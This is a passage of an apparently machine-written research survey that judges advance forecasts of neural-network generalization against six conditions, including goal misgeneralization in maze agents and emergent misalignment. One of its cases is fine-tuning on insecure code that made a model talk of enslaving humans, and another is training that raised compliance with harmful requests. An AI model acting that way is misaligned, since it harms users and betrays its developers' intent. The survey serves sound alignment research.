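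Under the paper's formula for the Brier score, a forecast of equal odds for three outcomes can score no worse than 0.222, but the paper reports an average of 0.246 for it. Brown and Young probably did not divide by the number of outcomes. The ranking of the methods would be the same either way, but a preregistered pass mark of, say, 0.1 would be much stricter without the division.

The average also doesn't show that at least one prediction failed. With the published constants, the update formula predicts that an agent trained on a red cross will value red at −0.19 and crosses at 1.63, and the real agent did strongly prefer crosses. For an agent trained on a red diamond, it predicts 0.67 for red and 0.76 for diamonds, nearly a tie, but the real agent strongly preferred red objects.

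The method may be wrong about red diamonds, or that agent may have been unusual. Brown and Young can't tell which, because they trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many permutations of colours and shapes in their training sequences serve a similar purpose to extra seeds. This is reasonable for averages, such as the general strength of crosses, but doesn't help with a particular agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If seeds make a large difference in Brown and Young's maze too, some of the remaining error is noise that no theory could predict from the training goals.

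### The six conditions

Unlike the 2023 forecasts, this study offers a procedure that anyone can repeat, compares it with sensible baselines and covers hundreds of agents, but it is still not a fair test of prediction in advance.

| Condition | Brown and Young's study |
|---|---|
| Dated before the result | No. The paper reports held-out evaluation and mentions no deposited predictions |
| Derived by a repeatable procedure | Yes. The paper gives the algorithm and all 57 constants |
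| Blind to the correlate | No. The researchers chose the colours and shapes and made them coincide in training, though they did not select agents for their outcome |
| New environments | Partly. The training sequences were of a new kind, but the maze and the features were the same |
| Scoring fixed beforehand | Partly. There are baselines and several measures, which rank the full method first, but no pass mark |
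| Published either way | Partly. The paper reports an altered version that does almost as well, but nobody had promised to publish a failure |

The lack of a date matters most for the test on two-stage agents, because the paper describes persistence and blocking in those agents before it introduces the method to explain them. The constants in the third row of the results came only from one-stage agents, but the two-stage results may have influenced the form of the method. The paper may not present the work in the order it was done, so this is a reason for caution and not proof that the method was fitted to the effects.

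The method does better on Worrall's test, which is whether the theorist needed the result to build the theory. Blocking follows from two assumptions, that the values of colour and shape are added together and that training stops once the goal's value reaches a target. The theorist doesn't have to adjust any constant to produce it. Someone could have adopted both assumptions for their simplicity or borrowed them from the 1972 theory.

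The more serious limit is that the method only covers features its designers listed. It can't forecast that an agent will prefer large objects, or objects near a wall, because size and position aren't on the list. Adding one colour would require 11 more entries in the saliency matrix, and researchers can only get them by observing how agents respond to that colour. *Where do LLM values come from* raises a related objection to an earlier method for language models, which predicts unintended behaviour from training data but requires someone to specify the type of behaviour to test for.

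Brown and Young also used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. They expect the saliency matrix to depend on the design, since they think shapes outweigh colours because the networks are convolutional. An engineer with a new kind of agent would therefore have to train a set of similar agents and observe them out of distribution before making the first forecast. That may be affordable for small maze agents but would be very expensive for a large language model.

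### What a sealed follow-up would look like

The easiest follow-up would be to freeze the 57 published constants and use them to forecast the preferences of agents with three training stages, which Brown and Young have not trained. The published constants give the following forecasts for an agent that trains on a red cross, then a red diamond, then a blue diamond, and then has to choose between a red ring and a blue ring.

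| Forecast | Red ring | Blue ring | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages count | 34 percent | 13 percent | 53 percent |
| Only the last stage counts | 5 percent | 38 percent | 57 percent |

The two forecasts favour different objects, so even a rough experiment could distinguish between them. The red-diamond agent offers another good test. The constants imply that, given a choice between a red ring and a blue diamond, it will take the ring 25 percent of the time, the diamond 33 percent and neither 42 percent. If most of a new batch of red-diamond agents clearly prefer the ring, the method is wrong about them and the original agent was not a fluke.

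The forecaster would deposit the constants and code, and someone else would draw the training sequences at random and train agents on each with several seeds. Scoring only the pairs where the full method and the version that ignores training order predict that the agent will prefer different objects would show whether accounting for order improves the predictions.

This test would still cover only one maze. To test the method in other games, the forecaster would train one-stage agents in each game, fit a new saliency matrix to their choices, and deposit forecasts for agents that train on two goals, one after the other. These forecasts would have to beat both the last-stage rule and the version of the method that ignores the order of the stages. Whoever builds the test levels should also vary some features that aren't on the forecaster's list. Any strong preference that depends on one of those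 features should count against the method.

Brown and Young invite others to improve on their results using the same dataset. That is a good way to develop better methods, but testing those methods requires new agents.

### Successors in language models

Nobody seems to have published a replication yet. Brown and Young's research agenda, *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* (2026), lists four assumptions: that behaviour out of distribution has some structure, that a few interpretable variables can capture it, that information about training is enough to predict those variables, and that what researchers learn from similar systems will carry over to new training sequences and situations. They consider the maze study initial evidence for all four in one toy setting. They are mainly unsure whether the approach will work for language models, where they say nobody has directly demonstrated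 the last two assumptions. They are trying it on models trained to have particular character traits, and also want to test other network designs and longer training sequences.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) call the maze study a particularly interesting proposal, but they ran a different experiment, in which they taught a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. At first the model answered as each character about half the time. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, it always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40 percent to zero, although they were the same questions with a different label.

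Their explanation is that training selects among behaviours the model already has. They prove two results for a simplified learner that mixes fixed behaviours. The behaviours that earn the most reward take over, and if two of these earn equal reward, the one that was more common at the start becomes even more common relative to the other. The second result is directly relevant to whether a model learns a proxy goal or the intended one.

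One experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues gives a rough check of the theorem. They trained a model on three characters that answer questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. The characters made up 80, 15 and 5 percent of the training data, so the ratio of the 2025 character to the 2026 character started at 3 to 1. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 rewards these two characters equally. Afterwards the model used the 2025 character 81 percent of the time, so the ratio had risen, as the theorem implies, to at least 81 to 19, or 4.3 to 1. But the researchers planted all the characters, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have identified such behaviours in an ordinary model before training.

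Evidence on whether the effects of early training persist in language models is mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how they should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Models with identical alignment training could adopt different values depending on the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less lasting effects. Training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI changed behaviour in situations close to those documents, but made no detectable difference in tests where the models acted as agents. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the earlier documents. In Brown and Young's simplest equations, by contrast, a second goal that shares no features with the first does not change the first goal's value. A version for language models would need to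 let later training weaken earlier values and specify how fast this happens.

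## Advance predictions in other studies of how networks generalize

Neither the 2023 maze forecasts nor latent policy gradients meet all six conditions. Researchers have also forecast other aspects of generalization, such as when a network will stop memorizing its training examples, or how training a language model to have one trait will change its other traits. If a theory has passed a fair test on one of these questions, a similar test for goals would look more promising, although the theory itself might not apply to goals.

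### Grokking

A network sometimes memorizes its training examples, fails on new ones, and then, after much more training, suddenly gets the new ones right. Researchers call this grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed a theory of it and used that theory to predict behaviour that nobody had reported. The two lead researchers had also worked on the DeepMind cases of goal misgeneralization.

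Varma and colleagues' theory is about circuits, the mechanisms inside a network that compute its answers. Suppose one circuit has memorized the training examples and another has learned the general rule. Both get the training examples right, so training accuracy doesn't distinguish them. But training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which favours the circuit that can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. They call that circuit more efficient. In their account, a network groks when the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

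Every new training example gives the memorizing circuit more to store, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. The general circuit handles new examples without changing, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than that, it should go back to memorizing and become less accurate on unseen examples. Varma and colleagues named this "ungrokking". They predicted that test accuracy would drop sharply around the critical size and the final accuracy would not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

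They tested this on addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Accuracy on unseen sums fell from very high to almost zero within a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the curves were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. They saw the same pattern on many other tasks.

The most impressive prediction is that more weight decay won't change how much the network forgets, even though weight decay drives the whole process in this theory. If the curves had separated, the argument had no adjustable number that could have been changed to fit them.

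Their other new phenomenon, semi-grokking, is weaker evidence. Near the critical dataset size, training might settle on one circuit or keep a mixture of both, and a mixture would give middling accuracy. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory allows either outcome, so finding no semi-grokking would not have refuted it. They trained 200 networks, ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes, in a range where they hoped random variation would make the two circuits evenly matched. At least six clearly ended with middling accuracy.

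Varma and colleagues describe their results as "surprising advance predictions", but the main text of their paper mentions no dated record of them, so readers have to trust the claim that the predictions came first. The theory also doesn't give the critical size, which they had to estimate separately. Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, which the researchers accept as a sign that their explanation is incomplete.

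In goal misgeneralization, the intended goal and the proxy also fit the training data equally well, but the theory's argument doesn't apply to CoinRun when every training level has the coin at the end. A network that moves right doesn't have to store anything new for each additional level, so the proxy stays just as efficient, and adding such levels would not favor the intended goal. The argument might apply if a few training levels had the coin elsewhere, because an agent that otherwise moves right would have to memorize each exception. The number of different exceptions should then matter as well as their share. Someone could test this by placing the coin at random in 2 percent of levels and varying the total number of levels. The prediction would be uncertain, though, because an agent can also ignore the exceptions and accept a slightly lower reward.

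### A preregistered contest between two rules

*Natural Ungrokking*, the 2026 study that set aside three seeds for later predictions, examines something closer to a contest between an intended goal and a proxy. It trained a small language model on web text and tested whether the model matched pronouns to names, for example by continuing "Sue cried because" with "she". This rule competes with a simpler habit of writing "he", the more common pronoun. The rule and the habit give different answers after "Sue cried because" but the same answer after "Tom cried because", much as going to the coin and moving right produce the same behavior when the coin is at the end of the level.

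After 925 training steps, the model got 94 percent of the items like Sue's right. By the end of training, it had lost the rule and got almost none of them right, even though the training text still contained the evidence for the rule. It still got every item like Tom's right.

The researchers recorded 42 predictions, each before reading the relevant data. Twenty-two passed, 12 failed, and eight could not be scored because validity checks failed. The predictions about direction did best. As the researchers expected, rules survived where the training text often supported them. When they edited children's stories so that "he" followed girls' names instead of "she", the model lost the rule in all three runs. But adding evidence back to the web text did not restore the rule, even at three times the density that had preserved it in the stories. Half of the scored predictions about restoring it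 failed.

The study also registered a quantitative theory, in which whether the model keeps or loses a rule depends on the ratio between the evidence for the rule and the evidence for the habit that competes with it. Both of its predictions about how this ratio would rank the rules failed. For example, the two rules about gender, which the model lost, should have had the lowest ratios in the web text, but they had ratios of 6.9, higher than the 2.5 and 4.9 of two other rules.

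When the researchers looked into this, they found that their counting program had missed every girl's name in the web text. A simpler count gives the pronoun rule a ratio of 0.46, which fits the theory well. But they chose this count after seeing the result, and they say the question remains open until they examine the seeds they set aside. Without the registration, they could have published the simpler count as a successful prediction, and readers would have had no way to know it was chosen afterward.

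This is the best-documented advance test of a theory in the area, and the theory's most precise predictions failed. Its correct predictions about direction still suggest that someone could forecast whether an agent will keep an intended goal by counting how often training separates that goal from the proxy. They don't help when training never separates the two, because the web text did contain sentences that supported "she" over "he".

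### A competition with hidden tasks

In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) invited teams to predict how well a trained network generalizes. Each team submitted a complexity measure, a formula or program that assigns a number to a trained network. The organizers used these numbers to rank networks by generalization gap, the difference between their accuracy on training examples and on unseen ones. According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), the organizers varied the networks' depth, learning rate and other settings while keeping their training accuracy roughly equal. The teams developed their measures on one group of tasks, and the organizers scored them on four others the teams had not seen.

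According to *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), the organizers scored each measure by how much information it added about the generalization gap when some of the network's settings were already known. If deeper networks happened to generalize better, a measure that only detected depth would therefore score low.

*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning measure, which combined how neatly a network's internal representations cluster with how accurately the network classifies blends of its training examples. Natekar and Sharma took the idea from theories about human vision, but presented it as a practical measure rather than one derived from a theory of training. The results on the hidden tasks therefore showed which measure worked best, but didn't confirm an explanation of why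 networks generalize.

A test about goals needs the same division of labour, but it couldn't use the winning measure, because the generalization gap doesn't show which goal an agent has learned. A CoinRun agent that moves right does just as well on new levels as on old ones if the coin is still at the end, so it would have almost no gap. The measures also need a trained network, so they can't be used before training. An organizer could keep the format but ask for programs that read a description of the training levels and output a probability for each candidate goal.

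### Minimax regret

Only one theory in this section is directly about learned goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training which comes close enough to minimizing worst-case regret rules out goal misgeneralization. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of this falls at most ε short of perfect play in any level, and so at most ε short on average over any mix of levels it meets later. The guarantee covers only levels that training could have used, and it assumes that the reward is still correct in unusual levels.

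From this one can predict that regret-based training will do better than ordinary training when only a few levels separate the intended goal from the proxy. Ordinary training draws levels at random, so it rarely shows the agent one of these. Regret-based training adds an adversary, a program that looks for levels where the agent scores far below the best possible and repeats them. If the agent ignores cheese that isn't in the corner, the adversary should find such levels and repeat them until the agent learns to get the cheese.

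The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. In the corner maze, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the corner unless at least about 10 percent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. Every regret-based method the researchers tried produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1 percent of the levels did. Ordinary training also needed about 10 percent in a version of the game with keys and chests, but only 1 percent in a maze where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. The theory does not explain this tenfold difference between games.

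The results departed from the theorem in two ways. The theorem applies however rare the distinguishing levels are, but each regret-based method started to fail when their share of the training levels fell below some threshold. The adversary can only repeat levels it has already encountered. When the researchers let one method edit levels in ways that could move the cheese out of the corner, it prevented misgeneralization even though the cheese was in the corner in all the original training levels.

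The other departure came in the game with keys and chests. An adversary has to estimate how well an agent could have done in a level, and in practice it uses the best score the agent has ever had there. In a level with ten keys and three chests, the agent rarely reaches a high score by chance. The estimate is then too low, so the estimated regret is small and the adversary doesn't repeat the level. With this estimate, the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training. With the true maximum score, which the researchers could calculate for these games, the same method worked at every share they tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

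The theorem concerns an ideal that the methods failed to reach, so these departures don't refute it. But a forecast that regret-based training would beat ordinary training would have been wrong for one of the methods in one of the three games. The theorem also doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn when training falls short of the ideal. And Abdel Sadek and colleagues planted the correlates themselves, in games modelled on the older experiments.

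### What people expected of emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI reported that a little fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model) on insecure computer code could make a helpful language model malicious in general. They called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how Betley and his colleagues discovered that training a model on insecure code can make it misaligned on unrelated questions. Betley called it "a totally accidental finding". They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure answers, as part of a study of how well models understand themselves. When they asked the model to rate its own alignment out of 100, it answered 40. They then tried harmless questions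 about boredom, wishes and the future of AI, and got answers about enslaving humans. The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on selected questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set.

Owain Evans, who leads the group, knows of no theory or argument that had predicted the result. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he describes a small survey in which the team asked people to predict the result without revealing it, and the respondents did not expect it.

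The respondents did not know the result, which cannot be said of most forecasters in this field. But the team ran the survey because the result had surprised them, and people will forecast badly if they are asked only about surprising results. A fairer survey would have included similar experiments that came out differently. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, showed no misalignment after the same training unless the question asked for code. GPT-4o itself mostly stayed aligned when the training examples had users asking for insecure code for a security class. Someone who always answered "no broad misalignment" would have been right about both.

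Evans now suggests that a model can more easily play an assistant who is bad in general than one who is bad only when writing code, because the text it first learned from contains few characters like that. Weaker models may be less affected because they don't understand why the code is harmful. Both ideas are plausible, and Evans doesn't claim they fully explain the results. But they came after the results, and the same appeal to simplicity could have explained a model that learned only to write bad code.

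The group's later paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), involved more guessing in advance. For one experiment the researchers assembled 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, each harmless on its own. They must have suspected what a model might infer, but they chose the facts to make that inference possible, much as Barnett chose the ratio of keys to chests. A correct guess here is therefore weak evidence that they could predict the effects of a dataset someone else had collected for another purpose.

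### Theory, judgement and earlier results

After these surprises, several groups tried to forecast the effects of fine-tuning before running it. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) made the most useful comparison in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, because they tested forecasts from different sources against the same results. They trained three language models towards each of 24 traits in turn, including cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness, and measured how the other traits changed.

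Claude Opus 5.5 made forecasts from a description of the experiment, without access to the results. In one version it had to assume that traits go together in language models as they do in people. In others it followed a different theory or relied on its own judgement. The researchers scored each set of forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the effects in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

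| Forecast | What it rests on | Correlation with the results |
|---|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | Earlier results | 0.71 |
| Telling the model to show the trait, without training | A cheap experiment | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without a theory | Judgement | About 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 applying human psychology | A theory | 0.32 |
| The same effect in reverse (how B changed A, to predict how A changes B) | An assumption of symmetry | 0.18 |

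The theory from psychology predicted the effects no better than Claude did without a theory. It was also wrong about one of the effects that matter most for safety. In people, cooperativeness correlates with caring about others, but training the models to be cooperative made them show less concern for users and comply more with harmful requests. When the three models forecast their own changes, they got the direction right 60 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Claude.

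By far the best guide was a trial run on another model, so that is the baseline a theory would have to beat.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) warns against relying on results from other models. It fine-tuned snapshots of a model, saved at different points in its original training, on the same insecure code. Some snapshots became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction several times as the original training progressed. A forecast based on the data alone would have been the same for every snapshot, so it would have been wrong about many of them.

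### Reading the model before training it

One response is to measure the model itself before fine-tuning, as Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 with persona vectors. They average a network's internal activity over answers that show a trait, such as malice, and over answers that show the opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages. If a set of training examples produces activity that points along this vector, fine-tuning on those examples should strengthen the trait.

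Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested persona vectors and some rival methods on a larger scale. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. They trained four models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, using two training methods, and measured how far the training moved each model towards each of the 66. If two values have similar vectors, training a model on one should also strengthen the other.

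The best methods based on internal activity reached a correlation of 0.45 with the results. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05, so a forecaster who reasoned from what the values mean would have done little better than chance. Liu and colleagues put the ceiling for methods of this type at 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions but the effects of training may not be. For example, training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

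They read the network layer where adding the vector changed the model's behaviour most on a separate set of questions, so the results they were trying to predict did not influence the choice of layer.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reported a more striking number but did not take that precaution. They measured a model's internal activity before fine-tuning and compared the activity that each question produced with the average for the harmful training examples. The closer the two were, the more malicious the model's answer to that question was after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, for each combination they reported the layer where the correlation was strongest, which they could know only from the results. The pattern appeared in many layers, so it is probably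 real, but a forecaster who had to choose the layer beforehand would have got a weaker correlation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

Li and colleagues then ran a better test, an intervention whose result could have gone the other way. Everyday questions are closer to training examples in which users ask for advice than to examples in which they ask for code. If distance matters, training on the same bad content rewritten as code should produce fewer misaligned answers. The rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5 percent, but the researchers had not predicted how large the drop would be.

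The size of an effect is harder to predict than its direction. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) summarizes the model's internal activity on the training data, feeds that summary into the untrained model, and observes how its answers change. In one test, it forecast that a behaviour would appear in 23 percent of answers, but after training the behaviour appeared in 63 percent, so a guess of 50 percent would have been closer. The method still improved on simple keyword searches of the data, which had found no sign of the behaviour.

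### A predictor fitted to earlier cases

Chen and colleagues, whose forecaster beat a constant forecast on their benchmark, took a more pragmatic approach. Their forecaster relies on four numbers:

- how often the failure, such as deception or sycophancy, appeared in earlier cases;
- how strongly the new dataset pushes towards that failure;
- how strongly it pushes towards whichever failure it encourages most;
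- how often the model already shows the failure.

An AI agent reads the dataset and writes a report, which a language model uses to produce the second and third numbers. A logistic regression, fitted to the results for 12 weaker models, turns all four numbers into a probability. Chen and colleagues tested it on 426 cases involving five stronger models and datasets that they had not used for fitting.

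The regression relies almost entirely on the third number. This fits the idea that harmful data gives a model a generally bad character instead of one specific fault. It also means the forecaster is better at recognizing dangerous data than at predicting which failure will follow.

Fitting made a large difference to the probabilities but little to the ranking. When GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was given the same four numbers, it ranked the cases by risk almost as well as the regression did. But its Brier score was 0.206, worse than that of the constant forecast that the regression had beaten.

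The forecaster predicts fairly well for new models in this benchmark, but Chen and colleagues wrote many of the datasets to cause a particular failure, or mixed such examples into ordinary data. They measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecaster to clean up real training data, models trained on the cleaned data made fewer misaligned choices on these questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

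More basically, predictors of this kind may not work for learned goals because they all concern models that learn by imitating example answers, whereas an agent in CoinRun learns from reward. Hunter and colleagues trained models towards the same traits in both ways, and the side effects of the two methods had a correlation of only 0.42. A predictor fitted to imitation would therefore need new data before anyone could trust it on reinforcement learning, even for the same traits in the same model.

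### The six conditions

The 2020 competition meets the most conditions, but its entrants predicted a single number about networks that already existed. Among the tests of a theory, *Natural Ungrokking* had the best procedure.

| Study | Source of the forecast | Dated | Repeatable | Blind to the correlate | New environments | Scoring fixed | Published either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
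| Varma and colleagues | Theory | No public record | Mostly; critical size estimated separately | No; they chose the tasks and dataset sizes | Yes; new phenomena | No pass mark | No promise |
| *Natural Ungrokking* | Theory, plus expected directions | Yes, in the researchers' own files | Yes | Partly; "he" was already more common, but they chose the rules | Partly; some models came from other groups | Yes | Yes; all failures listed |
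| 2020 competition | Measures of trained networks | Yes; submitted before scoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a ranking without a pass mark | Mostly; organizers scored the entries |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Theorem | No public record | Yes, for the direction | No; they planted it | Partly; modelled on older games | No pass mark | No promise, but departures reported |
| Emergent misalignment survey | People's judgement | Partly; the team already knew the result | No | No; the team chose a surprising result | Yes | None described | No promise |
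| Hunter and colleagues | A language model, with and without theories | Partly; made without the results, but not deposited | Mostly; repeated forecasts varied | Partly; they chose the traits but scored all pairs | Yes | No pass mark | No promise, but weak results reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Measurements of the untrained model | No public record | Yes | Partly; the values came from Anthropic | Yes | No pass mark | No promise, but weak results reported |
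| Li and colleagues | Measurements of the untrained model | No; best layer chosen afterwards | Partly | No; most datasets were known to cause the effect | Partly | No pass mark | No promise |
| Chen and colleagues | Predictor fitted to earlier cases | No public record | Yes | No; they wrote or altered many of the datasets | Yes; models and datasets held out | Baselines, but no pass mark | No promise |
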